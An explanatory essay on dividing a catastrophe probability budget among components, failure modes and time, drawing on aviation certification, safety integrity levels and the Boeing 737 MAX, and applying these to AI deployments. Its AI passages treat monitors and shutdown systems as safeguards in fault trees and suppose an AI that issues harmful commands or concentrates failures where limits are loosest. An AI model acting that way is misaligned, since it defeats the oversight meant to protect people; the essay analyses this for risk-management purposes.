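# How to divide a total catastrophe budget among components, failure modes and time

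## What a catastrophe budget is and how probabilities add up

A catastrophe budget is the highest total probability of catastrophe that people accept for a system over a stated period. The system might be an aircraft type, a nuclear reactor or an AI model in public use, and the period is usually its whole working life. Because the limit applies to the total, every part that could fail and every year of operation uses part of the same budget. Apportionment means dividing the budget into smaller limits, called shares.

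The established term closest to "catastrophe budget" is "risk threshold". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines a risk threshold as a likelihood paired with a severity of harm. It cites American aviation, where failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight hour. A catastrophe budget fixes the severity in advance and limits the likelihood over a whole lifetime instead of per hour.

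AI developers rarely set a catastrophe budget. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that the leading companies rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. The companies tend to judge each risk separately and often have no explicit criteria for combining several risks into one verdict. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer's framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance as a quantified probability and severity. Safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, come closer to setting a budget. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals for safety cases arguing that the probability of an AI catastrophe stays below a threshold during a deployment window. That threshold is in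 effect a catastrophe budget, and whoever writes the case has to show that the combined probability of many separate dangers stays below it.

In a hypothetical example, a company deploys an AI system for five years, and its regulator accepts a total probability of catastrophe of 1 in 1,000 over that period. The figure was chosen only to make the arithmetic easy.

### What a budget can be divided among

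The company might divide the budget among components, the parts of the system, allowing 4 in 10,000 for the AI model, 3 in 10,000 for the software that monitors it and 3 in 10,000 for the staff who oversee both. It could instead divide the budget among failure modes, the ways things can go wrong, such as help with a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid. It could also divide it by period, with a limit for each year or each new release. If several companies run such systems under one national total, the regulator has to divide that total among actors, in this case the companies.

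Adding up failure probabilities by component can give a different total from adding them up by failure mode. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), a manual for NASA, gives the example of two amplifiers wired so that either can do the job alone. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. An engineer who counts by component, and assumes that any failure brings down the system, gets 2 in 1,000. But 90% of amplifier failures are open circuits, which leave the other amplifier working. An engineer who counts by failure mode treats only the remaining 10% as critical and gets 2 in 10,000, a tenth of the first estimate.

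*CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026), a recent AI proposal, divides a risk budget among datasets, hardware and models. The budget limits expected harm (the size of each possible harm weighted by its probability), so it is not a catastrophe budget in the strict sense. The paper treats the split as a working allocation and does not claim that the three sources are independent. Its formulas show that separate shares are stricter than the total they came from, a drawback that applies to probabilities as well. If every component stays within its share, the total stays within the budget. But the total can also stay within the budget when a component exceeds its share, as hardware might if it ran slightly over while the model ran far under. In return for the stricter limits, the company can check each part separately.

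### Alternatives add, joint failures multiply

Suppose that any one of several events is enough to cause the catastrophe. For two events A and B, the rule for this OR combination is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The last term removes the cases counted twice. It can never be negative, so leaving it out can only make the answer too high. For any number of events, the chance that at least one happens is therefore at most the sum of their separate chances, a result called the union bound.

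Three failure modes with probabilities of 4, 3 and 3 in 10,000 add up to 10 in 10,000, the whole of the example budget. If no two can happen together, the probability that at least one happens is exactly that sum. If they are independent, meaning that one makes the others neither more nor less likely, the probability is about 9.997 in 10,000. If the two less likely failures happen only when the most likely one does, it is 4 in 10,000. It can never exceed the sum, so the company can safely divide the budget by addition without knowing how the failures are related. But the sum covers only the failure modes that somebody thought of, so a careful company would hold back part of the budget for the rest.

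Now suppose that the catastrophe needs two failures together, as when a dangerous command has to get past two safeguards. The rule for this AND combination is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Suppose two safeguards each miss 1 dangerous command in 100. If the misses are independent, both safeguards miss 1 in 10,000. If the second safeguard misses half of what the first one missed, the figure is 1 in 200, which is fifty times worse. If it misses everything the first one missed, the figure is 1 in 100 and the second safeguard adds nothing. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn more generally that without independence, the true probability may be far above the product. A shared cause, such as the same blind spot in both safeguards, is enough to do this. Ignoring dependence therefore makes a sum too high, which is harmless for safety, but tends to make a product too low, which understates the risk.

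### Accumulation over time

Years are alternatives too, since a catastrophe in any one of them breaks the budget. Let p be the chance of catastrophe in one period, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through n periods safely is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 2 in 10,000 a year, the cumulative probability of a catastrophe is 2 in 10,000 after one year, almost 4 in 10,000 after two, and 9.996 in 10,000 after five, just under the example budget of 10 in 10,000. If the company runs the system for a sixth year at the same rate, the total rises to about 12 in 10,000, which exceeds the budget even though the annual risk hasn't changed.

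Dividing the budget over short periods makes each share very small. Five years contain about 1,826 days, so an equal daily share of a 1 in 1,000 budget is roughly 1 in 1.8 million. A chance of one in a million per day would add up to about 1.8 in 1,000 over the five years, nearly twice the budget. If the AI system takes a million actions a day, the average allowance per action is about 1 in 1.8 trillion.

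For continuous operation engineers use a hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. At a constant rate λ over a time t, the total probability is

P = 1 − e^(−λt).

At a constant rate λ, the probability of at least one catastrophe in time t is 1 − e^(−λt). Stamatelatos and colleagues note that this is close to λt when λt is below about 0.1. For example, a rate of 0.0002 a year over five years gives λt = 0.001, and the exact probability is 0.0009995. Dividing a small total probability by the time gives the approximate rate, so 0.001 over five years is 0.0002 a year, or about 23 in a billion per hour. The approximation fails for large risks. At a rate of 0.3 a year, λt reaches 1.5 after five years, which cannot be a probability, while the exact formula gives 0.78.

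The rate does not have to be constant, because the budget limits only the total. A company that ran a risk of 6 in 10,000 in the first year and 1 in 10,000 in each of the next four would have the same total risk.

### Fault trees and cut sets

Real systems mix both kinds of combination. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from the harmful event at the top and breaks it down into smaller failures, joined by AND and OR. One small tree for the example deployment looks like this:

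```
         Harmful command takes effect
                      |
                     AND
            __________|__________
           |                     |
   A: AI issues a               OR
   harmful command         ______|______
                          |             |
                    B: monitor     C: shutdown
                    misses it         fails
```

A cut set is a combination of basic failures that is enough to cause the top event. Here, A and B form a cut set, and so do A and C. All three together are also a cut set, but not a minimal one, because removing either B or C would still leave enough to cause the top event. Analysts work with minimal cut sets because each is a distinct way for the top event to happen.

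Suppose that over the five years A has a probability of 2 in 100, B of 3 in 100 and C of 2 in 100, all independent. The cut set of A and B then has a probability of 6 in 10,000, and the cut set of A and C has 4 in 10,000. They add up to 1 in 1,000, which is the whole budget. (The exact figure is 9.88 in 10,000, because the sum double-counts the case in which all three fail.) Multiplying within each cut set assumes independence, but adding the cut sets does not. The tree also shows where improvements help most. Halving A's probability halves the total, while halving B's reduces it by only 3 in 10,000.

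A fault tree counts only the routes to failure that its analysts list. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that a calculated top-event probability of one in a billion or less generally means that the analysts have overlooked more likely routes. Listing the routes is harder for AI. An engineer can draw a power network as generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that modern neural networks cannot be divided into components in this way, and that an AI system may itself find failure paths that nobody drew. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, still count fault trees among the tools that can be adapted to AI. That seems right for the safeguards around a model, but the model itself remains a single box in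 the tree, and the 2 in 100 for box A cannot be calculated from the failure rates of its parts.

### Frequencies and degrees of belief

What such a number means depends on where it comes from. On one reading, a probability is a frequency, the proportion of many similar trials in which the event occurs. This works for valves and pumps, which fail often enough for engineers to count, but works badly for events that happen once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains that a coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, whatever its bias. Likewise, a five-year deployment that happens once has a catastrophe frequency of either 0 or 1. An analyst can place it in a larger class, such as all AI deployments or all new technologies, but the frequency then depends on the class, and it is far from obvious which class is right.

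On the other reading, a probability is a degree of belief, or how confident somebody is. One traditional way to measure it is to find the price at which the person would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet. Someone who thinks an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance should regard $1 as a fair price for a bet that pays $1,000. This method works less well for catastrophes, because the winner may be unable to use the money.

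Probability estimates for AI catastrophe are mostly degrees of belief. Ziosi and colleagues note that there are no relevant historical data on loss of control over AI. Touzet and colleagues trace much of the uncertainty about AI to incomplete knowledge, partly because the record is thin and partly because developers do not fully understand how their own models work. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore recommend estimating likelihoods in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, rather than as precise values. Such bands are awkward for budgeting, because a failure mode that experts place between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 might use anywhere from a tenth of the example budget to all of it.

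The arithmetic applies to both kinds of probability. The usual argument for applying it to degrees of belief is that someone whose beliefs break the rules would accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Beliefs that follow the rules can still be very wrong, but checking them against the rules can reveal mistakes. For example, if an expert puts each of ten failure modes at 1 in 10,000 and regards the list as complete, the union bound limits the total to 1 in 1,000, so the expert would be mistaken to put it at 1 in 100.

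### Guaranteed-safe AI

One research program aims to replace some of this judgment with proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses "guaranteed safe AI" to mean systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a proof that anyone can check, or a comparable assurance such as a bound on the probability of violation, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model, and the risk of model error accumulates with each step. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step a day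 and ε at one in a million, the guarantee would allow a failure probability of up to about 1.8 in 1,000 over five years, which is more than the example budget allows.

### The rival answers

Several fields have their own ways of dividing a total. Aircraft certification sets a fixed limit on the probability of each failure condition, which is a harmful state of the whole aircraft, whatever its cause. Industrial safety standards sort safety functions into broad bands of required reliability. Developers of guaranteed-safe AI could split the total among the world model, the specification, the verifier and the gap between assumed and actual conditions of use. Clinical trials divide an allowance for error among successive looks at the data, which resemble a company's repeated decisions to release new versions. A company could also choose when in the system's life to run the risk, or follow nuclear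 practice and limit both the rate of risk and temporary increases in it. Climate policy provides a model for sharing one total among countries. An opposing view is that nobody should divide a catastrophe probability at all.

The disagreement is about whether failures are independent enough to justify multiplying their probabilities, whether an AI system that optimizes for a goal will concentrate its failures wherever the limit is loosest, and whether testing or argument can ever confirm a share as small as 1 in 10,000.

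## Fixed shares for each failure condition, as in aircraft certification

Aircraft regulators fix the shares before anyone designs the aircraft. Every failure condition that could kill more than one person gets the same limit, an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, whichever system causes it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains how manufacturers can meet this limit in its advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which also has an appendix on where the number came from.

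### Deriving one in a billion

In the 1960s the British Civil Aviation Authority needed a safety standard for Concorde. It put the probability of a severe accident from all causes at about one in a million per flight hour. It roughly estimated that aircraft systems accounted for 10% of those accidents, which gave systems a budget of one in 10 million per flight hour.

At first the authority limited only that total. During certification it found that analyzing every hazard in order to add them all up was onerous and somewhat impractical. It therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

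10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982, and the number has not changed since.

The count of 100 was an assumption. If an aircraft has 300 catastrophic failure conditions and each is exactly at its limit, the total is 3 in 10 million, three times what the British authority intended. The current regulation, set out in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), limits each condition but not their sum. The original budget therefore holds only if the assumed count is still roughly right.

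### The case for fixing shares in advance

The main argument for fixed shares is that teams can work separately. An engineer who designs brakes has to know what happens to the aircraft when the brakes fail, but not how often the rudder fails. If the regulator limited only the total, nobody could approve the brakes until every other team had finished, and one bad result late in the project would force every team to renegotiate its allowance.

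Fixed shares also prevent a supplier with an expensive problem from bargaining for a larger share, because the limit depends only on how bad the failure would be.

Equal shares are wasteful, since some failures cost far more to prevent than others. The British authority accepted that waste to get a rule that people could apply. The safety record since then supports the rule, but it isn't evidence for the number alone. The FAA says it has kept the values because service experience has been acceptable, and it credits that experience to fail-safe design and engineering judgment as well as to the numerical limits.

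### Passing numbers down and checking them on the way up

Manufacturers usually follow ARP4761A, a guide from the engineering society SAE International, and the FAA accepts the guide's methods. Engineers draw the process as a V, with preliminary designs on the left and the finished aircraft on the right.

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they list what the aircraft has to do, such as climb, turn and stop, and ask what would follow if each function stopped working or worked incorrectly. They then classify each failure condition by severity, which determines its maximum probability per flight hour. The limit is about 1 in 100,000 for a "major" condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, about 1 in 10 million for a "hazardous" one, which might kill a small number of people, and 1 in 1 billion for a "catastrophic" one.

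In the next step, the preliminary system safety assessment, engineers use a fault tree to turn the limit for the whole aircraft into requirements for its parts. Suppose an aircraft would crash if it lost all pitch control, the ability to raise and lower its nose. Losing either hydraulic power or the flight computers would remove pitch control, so the tree has an OR gate, and the probabilities of its two branches must add up to no more than the limit. The engineers give each branch half the limit, 0.5 in a billion.

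The aircraft has two flight computers, and either can do the job alone. The computer branch is therefore an AND gate, where probabilities multiply, and the engineers take a square root instead of halving. If flights last one hour and the computers fail independently, each may fail with a probability of

√(5 × 10⁻¹⁰) ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

or about once in 45,000 hours. The computer supplier receives that figure as its requirement. It is a far easier target than one in a billion, but it depends on the computers having no shared cause of failure, which the engineers look for in a separate common mode analysis. For mistakes in design and software, the severity class sets how rigorous the development process must be.

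On the right side of the V, the engineers replace these targets with estimates for the finished design. Suppose that each computer turns out to fail 3 times in 100,000 hours. The probability that both fail in the same hour is then 0.9 in a billion, well over the branch's share. But if the hydraulic branch has a probability of only 0.1 in a billion, the two branches add up to exactly one in a billion and the aircraft still passes. Engineers can move probability between the branches of one tree in this way, but not from one failure condition to another, even if the first is far safer than required.

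### Hidden failures

Besides the numerical limit, the FAA sets separate limits for catastrophes that need only two failures, one of which could stay hidden for more than one flight. The FAA's circular illustrates these separate limits with a fault tree for a single catastrophic condition on an aircraft whose flights last 2.5 hours. The tree has seven minimal cut sets. In the table, A marks an active failure, which completes the cut set during the flight, and L marks a latent failure, which nobody notices when it happens.

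| Cut set | Active failure, chance per flight | Latent failure, chance of being present | Combined chance, per billion flights | Separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A001: 2.5 in 10 million | L001: 4 in 1,000 | 1.00 | Fails |
| 2 | A002: 5 in 100,000 | L003: 1 in 100,000 | 0.50 | Fails |
| 3 | A004: 2.5 in 100,000 | L003: 1 in 100,000 | 0.25 | Fails |
| 4 | A004: 2.5 in 100,000 | L005: 1 in 100,000 | 0.25 | Passes |
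| 5 | A002: 5 in 100,000; A005: 2.5 in 1 million | None | 0.125 | Do not apply |
| 6 | A003: 1.6 in 1 million | L004: 1 in 1 million | 0.002 | Passes |
| 7 | A002: 5 in 100,000 | L001: 4 in 1,000; L002: 5 in 10,000 | 0.10 | Do not apply |

The chances add up to about 2.2 in a billion per flight. Dividing by the flight's 2.5 hours gives about 0.9 in a billion per hour, so the design meets the main limit, but three of the cut sets still fail.

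Cut set 1 fails because its latent failure is too likely. L001 occurs at a rate of 4 in a million per hour, and mechanics check for it only every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it is present can reach 4 in 1,000, above the limit of 1 in 1,000. Checking every 250 hours would meet the limit.

Cut sets 2 and 3 fail because the risk remaining after L003 has happened is too high. Either A002 or A004 would then cause the catastrophe, and together they occur about 3 times in 100,000 hours, while the limit is about once. More frequent checks would not help, because the limit applies to the risk once L003 has already happened. The manufacturer would have to make the other two components more reliable, add another layer of protection, or install a monitor that reveals L003 at once.

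These extra limits exist because an average can hide a few very dangerous flights. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2022), the proposal that led to the current regulation, distinguishes average risk, on a typical flight, from specific risk, on a flight where a particular condition such as a latent failure is present. An aircraft flying with L003 has a risk of catastrophe of 3 in 100,000 per hour, 30,000 times the main limit. This raises the average only slightly, because L003 is present on so few flights.

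In 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 took off with an undetected contaminated valve in the system that controls the thrust reversers, which redirect engine thrust to slow an aircraft on the ground. The contamination and a short circuit together caused a reverser to deploy in flight, and 223 people died. The FAA also found later reports of latent failures that needed only one more failure to cause a catastrophe, including a faulty fire extinguisher switch that could have been catastrophic if an engine had caught fire.

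Under the 2024 regulation, a manufacturer may rely on the two limits only after showing that further protection against such a pair of failures is impractical. The design must still meet the main requirement of no more than 1 in a billion per hour. A design exactly at both limits would have a risk of 1 in 100,000 multiplied by 1 in 1,000, or 10 in a billion per hour, which is ten times too high.

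The calculation is also easy to get wrong. MathPages' *Failure Rates and Normalized Probabilities*, an unsigned technical note, examines a system with two components, either of which can fail unnoticed. In its example, mechanics check one component every 500 hours and the other every 2,500, and the average probability that both have failed is about 13 in a billion per flight hour. If somebody also checked before every flight whether both had failed, the figure would drop to about 0.27 in a billion. The note argues that the earlier edition of the SAE guide used the method that assumes this preflight check in an example without one, which would understate the risk by a factor of nearly fifty.

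### Why no single failure may cause a catastrophe

The regulation also forbids any catastrophic failure condition that results from a single failure, however unlikely. Designers have to assume that any one component can fail on any flight. If a part's failure alone would destroy the aircraft, the manufacturer therefore cannot justify the part by calculating that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

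Having two independent protections guards against errors in the calculation, because if the estimate for one is wrong, the other is still in place. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so a claim that one part fails on average only once in that time rests mostly on a model of how the part fails. The FAA notes that component failure data are usually not precise enough for accurate estimates.

Any set of failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent counts as a single failure, so the loss of two computers that share a power supply may count as one failure. The FAA makes an exception for failures that any experienced person would agree simply would not happen, but manufacturers cannot use probabilities to argue for it.

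### What the number does not promise

The FAA does not treat the probability values in its circular, including one in a billion, as accident-rate goals or expectations. Meeting them provides some evidence of compliance but may not be enough. If experience indicates that a failure can occur, a calculated probability below the limit is not conclusive.

The limit is also approximate. The FAA asks for a probability "on the order of" one in a billion, and a factor of three can count as being on that order. For very low probabilities, it may accept a larger factor case by case. If all 100 of the original conditions used the factor of three, that alone would raise the total to 3 in 10 million, three times the original budget.

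The FAA does not require probabilities for some dangers. It exempts certain evacuation equipment from the numerical limits because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine its probability. Instead, it requires particular design features or reliability tests. The FAA also considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to pilot errors. If a warning is recognizable and the required response does not overload the crew, the analysis can assume that the crew responds successfully, which is equivalent to giving pilot error a probability of zero in a fault tree.

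### The Boeing 737 MAX

That assumption mattered in the two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had larger engines than its predecessor, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down. When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail.

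The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, reviewed Boeing's analysis in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing had classified unintended MCAS activation as "major". On the FAA's scale, a major condition may be 10,000 times as probable as a catastrophic one, and the ban on single failures does not apply to it.

The classification depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would readily recognize the unwanted movement, counter it with the normal controls, act at once to relieve the force on the control column, and follow the procedure they had memorized. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance. Boeing also had pilots try the failure in a simulator, but the simulation reproduced only the stabilizer's movement, not the faulty sensor that might have caused it. The test pilots therefore did not face the other alarms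 that such a sensor would set off.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 20 degrees higher than the one on the other side. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew repeatedly countered it but did not fully counter the last few movements, and all 189 people on board died. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault and landed safely after switching off the electric stabilizer controls.

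On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew faced a similar fault. Flight data were consistent with the crew using the same cutoff switches, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. The data suggest the electric controls were back on shortly before the crash. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died.

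The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. But its chairman said in a press release that the report did not analyze the pilots' actions. In its review of the aircraft, FAA (2021) listed MCAS's use of a single angle-of-attack sensor as the first safety issue and MCAS's repeated commands as the second.

Boeing's mistake here was in deciding which limit applied, not in how the budget was divided, and more precise failure rates for the sensor would not have corrected it. Lauda Air was a similar case. Until that crash, incidents in service had suggested that a reverser deploying in flight at high power would not be catastrophic. Under the current circular, manufacturers should verify that crews will recognize a warning and can be expected to respond in time, but they still do not have to give a probability that crews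 will fail to do so.

### Applying the equal split to an AI deployment

A company could copy the British method by dividing the example budget of 1 in 1,000 over five years equally among 100 failure conditions. Each would get a share of 1 in 100,000, or about 0.23 in a billion per hour of operation, which is roughly a quarter of the aviation limit. If the company also followed the British authority in setting aside 90% of the total for causes outside its systems, each share would fall to 1 in a million over the five years.

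It is much less clear what the 100 conditions would be. Aircraft engineers get their list from the aircraft's functions, which they know before they design it. A general-purpose AI model has no fixed set of functions, because its users keep finding new ones. The company could list harmful outcomes instead, such as an attack on a power grid or help with a biological weapon. These would qualify as failure conditions, but many involve people causing them deliberately, and the FAA's analysis leaves out sabotage and similar intentional acts.

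A list of outcomes also has no natural length. "Cyberattack" could be one entry or ten, one for each kind of target. If every entry gets a fixed share and nobody limits the number of entries, a company can get ten times the allowance for cyberattacks by splitting them into ten entries. The regulator would have to either set the list or fix the total and reduce each share as the list grows.

The list would also be incomplete. Even for aircraft, the FAA relies on experienced engineering judgment to make sure that nothing is missing, and AI developers have far less experience. One response is to leave many of the shares unassigned. If the company identified 20 conditions and gave each 1 in 100,000, it would use 2 in 10,000 and leave 8 in 10,000 for the conditions it had missed. This is more honest than treating the list as complete, but nobody can check whether the missed conditions fit within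 the reserve.

The method works better for the safeguards around the model, which do have defined functions. A monitor has to detect harmful commands, and a shutdown system has to stop the AI. The separate limits can also be applied to these safeguards. The fault tree for the example deployment meets the budget, at just under 1 in 1,000. But if the shutdown system's 2 in 100 chance of failure comes from a fault that could appear at any time in the five years and stay unnoticed, that chance is 20 times the aviation limit for a latent failure. Testing the system every three months, and repairing it when necessary, would reduce the chance to about 1 in 1,000.

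Testing would not help with the other limit, which assumes the shutdown is already broken. A single harmful command is then enough to cause the catastrophe. The AI has a 2 in 100 chance of issuing one over the five years, which is 20 times the entire budget. To reduce this risk, the company would have to make the model itself safer, add another independent safeguard, or stop the AI as soon as the shutdown fails.

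## Levels of required reliability in place of exact probabilities

The failure rates in an aircraft's fault tree describe parts that wear out or break, not mistakes in the design. If a programmer writes a shutdown routine that ignores one sensor reading, every copy of the routine fails whenever that reading arrives and works the rest of the time. Engineers call this a systematic failure, and only a change to the design removes it. Industrial safety standards therefore state the required reliability as a broad band, and for software the band mainly determines how carefully people must design and check the system.

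Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, explains why levels are used instead of exact probabilities for software. Software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic, and nobody can calculate its reliability by adding up the random failure rates of its parts. Testing it long enough to be confident in its reliability would be impractical.

Design errors cause failures at some rate. The neglected sensor reading arrives every so often, and the routine fails when it does. But engineers don't know in advance which mistakes remain, and the rate changes when people use the system differently.

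### The four safety integrity levels

The best-known bands come from IEC 61508, a general standard for electrical and programmable safety systems from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its four safety integrity levels (SILs) apply to individual safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. If the plant needs the function no more than once a year, the SIL limits the chance that it fails when needed. Otherwise, the SIL limits dangerous failures per hour.

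| Level | Low demand: chance of failing when needed | High or continuous demand: chance of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

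The columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is roughly the number of hours in a year. The aviation limit of one in a billion per hour is at the strict end of SIL 4.

The level also determines how the developers must work. According to Redmill, SIL 1 calls for sound basic engineering, including a documented and repeatable process, thorough testing and independent assessment. Each higher level adds rigor.

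### Calculating the level from the missing protection

Engineers at chemical plants often choose the required level of reliability by layer-of-protection analysis. They estimate how often a dangerous event would begin, lower that estimate to account for existing protections, and compare the result with the rate the company will tolerate.

Suppose that a tank's pressure controller fails once in ten years, and that the tank explodes unless something intervenes. The company tolerates one such explosion in 100,000 years. Operators respond to an alarm but fail to stop the event 1 time in 5, and a relief valve fails 1 time in 10. The explosion rate is then

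0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002 per year,

or once in 500 years. That is 200 times the tolerable rate, so the company adds an automatic shutdown that may fail at most 1 time in 200. This falls within SIL 2.

The engineers have to pass on the figure of 1 in 200 along with the level, because a SIL 2 function may fail almost 1 time in 100. At that rate, the tank would explode about once in 50,000 years, twice as often as the company accepts. Because each level covers a range of probabilities, small errors in the estimates are less likely to change the level than the exact figure. If the operators failed half the time, the shutdown could fail at most 1 time in 500, which is still SIL 2. If the controller failed every year instead of every ten years, the requirement would be 1 in 2,000, or SIL 3.

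The answer changes if the layers are not independent. Suppose that the alarm and the shutdown use the same pressure sensor, and that it is broken 1 time in 500 when needed. Then only the relief valve is left, and the sensor fault alone causes explosions at a rate of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.00002 per year,

which is already twice the tolerable rate.

Like the aviation rule, the method limits each hazard but not their sum. A plant with 50 such hazards, each exactly at its limit, would therefore have a serious accident about once in 2,000 years. Some of the hazards may come from the safeguards themselves, as in Redmill's example of a fire system that releases a smothering agent into a room full of people when there is no fire.

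### Splitting a level between two designs

The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, has four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), from A to D, with D the strictest. Engineers choose the level by judging how severely a fault could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how easily the driver could keep control. Loss of braking on all wheels is rated ASIL D. Developing a whole system at the highest level is expensive, so some standards allow two independent parts to meet a requirement at lower levels.

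Under the standard's decomposition rules, two elements developed to ASIL B can together meet an ASIL D requirement, as can one at C and one at A. If A counts as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, the levels of the two elements must add up to the original level. If each step stood for a tenfold drop in failure probability, adding levels would be the same as multiplying probabilities, and multiplying them is correct only if the failures are independent.

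ISO 26262 therefore sets conditions on decomposition. Each element must be able to meet the safety requirement alone. The engineers must also show that no shared cause can plausibly defeat both elements and that a failure in one will not spread to the other. Decomposition relaxes only the rigor of development, so they must still integrate and test the combined system at the original level, and the numerical targets for random hardware failures do not change.

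Aviation has a similar rule in ARP4754, SAE International's guide to developing aircraft systems. It assigns development assurance levels from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, down to E, for those with no effect on safety. If a catastrophe requires errors in two independent functions, the manufacturer may develop both to level B, or one to A and the other to at least C. The guide distinguishes two kinds of independence. The functions should have different requirements, so that one misunderstanding does not affect both, and the manufacturer should develop their hardware and software separately, so that a shared design error is unlikely.

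Standards differ in how far they let the required level drop when there are two designs. ISO 26262 allows two equal elements to each be two levels below the original, but ARP4754 allows only one level. Redmill describes a British military standard from 1996, Defence Standard 00-56, that also allowed one level. Under it, two independent SIL 3 components could provide a SIL 4 function if the part combining them met SIL 4. These differences suggest that the size of the reduction is a matter of judgment. Experiments on separately written programs also give reason to doubt that their errors are independent.

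### Whether the process delivers the reliability

Redmill complains that people treat the level as proof. Some engineers assume that because they followed the process for a SIL, their system meets it. Others estimate a failure rate and claim the matching SIL without following the process. Suppliers advertise a "SIL 3 pump", although a pump's safety depends on the plant around it. Someone told Redmill that "two SIL 2s make a SIL 3", which IEC 61508 did not accept at the time. The 2010 edition allows a combination of sufficiently independent elements to claim one level higher than the elements themselves, but only for the rigor of their development.

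Redmill also sees a conflict with British law, which requires companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Engineers set the SIL before they design the system, but only during the design do they find out what is practicable. A team that has met its SIL may then stop, even if it could cheaply reduce the risk further.

A more serious objection is that the recommended methods may not produce the failure rates attached to the levels. *SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005) finds no technical basis for linking the two. Any link could hold only on average, and the number of faults also depends on the size of the program. A process that leaves 3 faults per 1,000 lines of code leaves 3 in a 1,000-line program and 3,000 in a million-line program, yet both developers could claim the same level.

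Bishop tests the link on a real project with 200,000 lines of new code and a process that complied with SIL 1. The developers had found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimates that 1 or 2 dangerous faults remained when operational testing began. To turn that count into a failure rate, he uses a worst-case formula. If N faults are present at the start of a test lasting T hours, and the developers fix each fault the first time it causes a failure, the failure rate afterward is at most

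N ÷ (e × T), where e ≈ 2.718.

The limit exists because testers soon find faults that cause frequent failures, and faults that rarely cause failures add little to the failure rate. The worst case is a fault that would cause about one failure during the whole test.

After 1,060 hours of testing, the formula gave a worst case of one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours between dangerous failures. The system then ran for 3,000 hours without one, so the prediction may have been pessimistic. Even an optimistic estimate, which Bishop admits he cannot justify, gives only 14,000 hours. The system was still acceptable because other protections limited the harm from its failures.

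These data come from one project, though Bishop says they are fairly typical of SIL 1 developments. The project shows that a team can follow the process and still have no good grounds for claiming the rate.

Both critics would keep the levels. Redmill defends them as targets that require more care where failure would do more harm, and says that following the process increases confidence in the result. Bishop calculates that each level requires a tenth as many dangerous faults as the one below, which partly justifies the extra work. He suggests defining software levels by the number of dangerous faults likely to remain. Under that definition, software tested for 10,000 hours would need a probability of about 99.97% of containing no dangerous fault to meet SIL 4.

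These are good reasons to use levels when deciding how much care to require. However, they do not justify entering a level's failure rate in a fault tree just because a team followed that level's process, and a catastrophe budget needs a number that people can enter in the tree.

### Levels for AI components

The link between process and reliability is even weaker for machine learning. Khlaaf (2023) points out in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that a model's developers decide how it learns but not what it learns. A careful design process therefore gives less assurance about the model's behavior than it would for ordinary software. Khlaaf adds that established checks such as formal verification did not yet transfer to such models.

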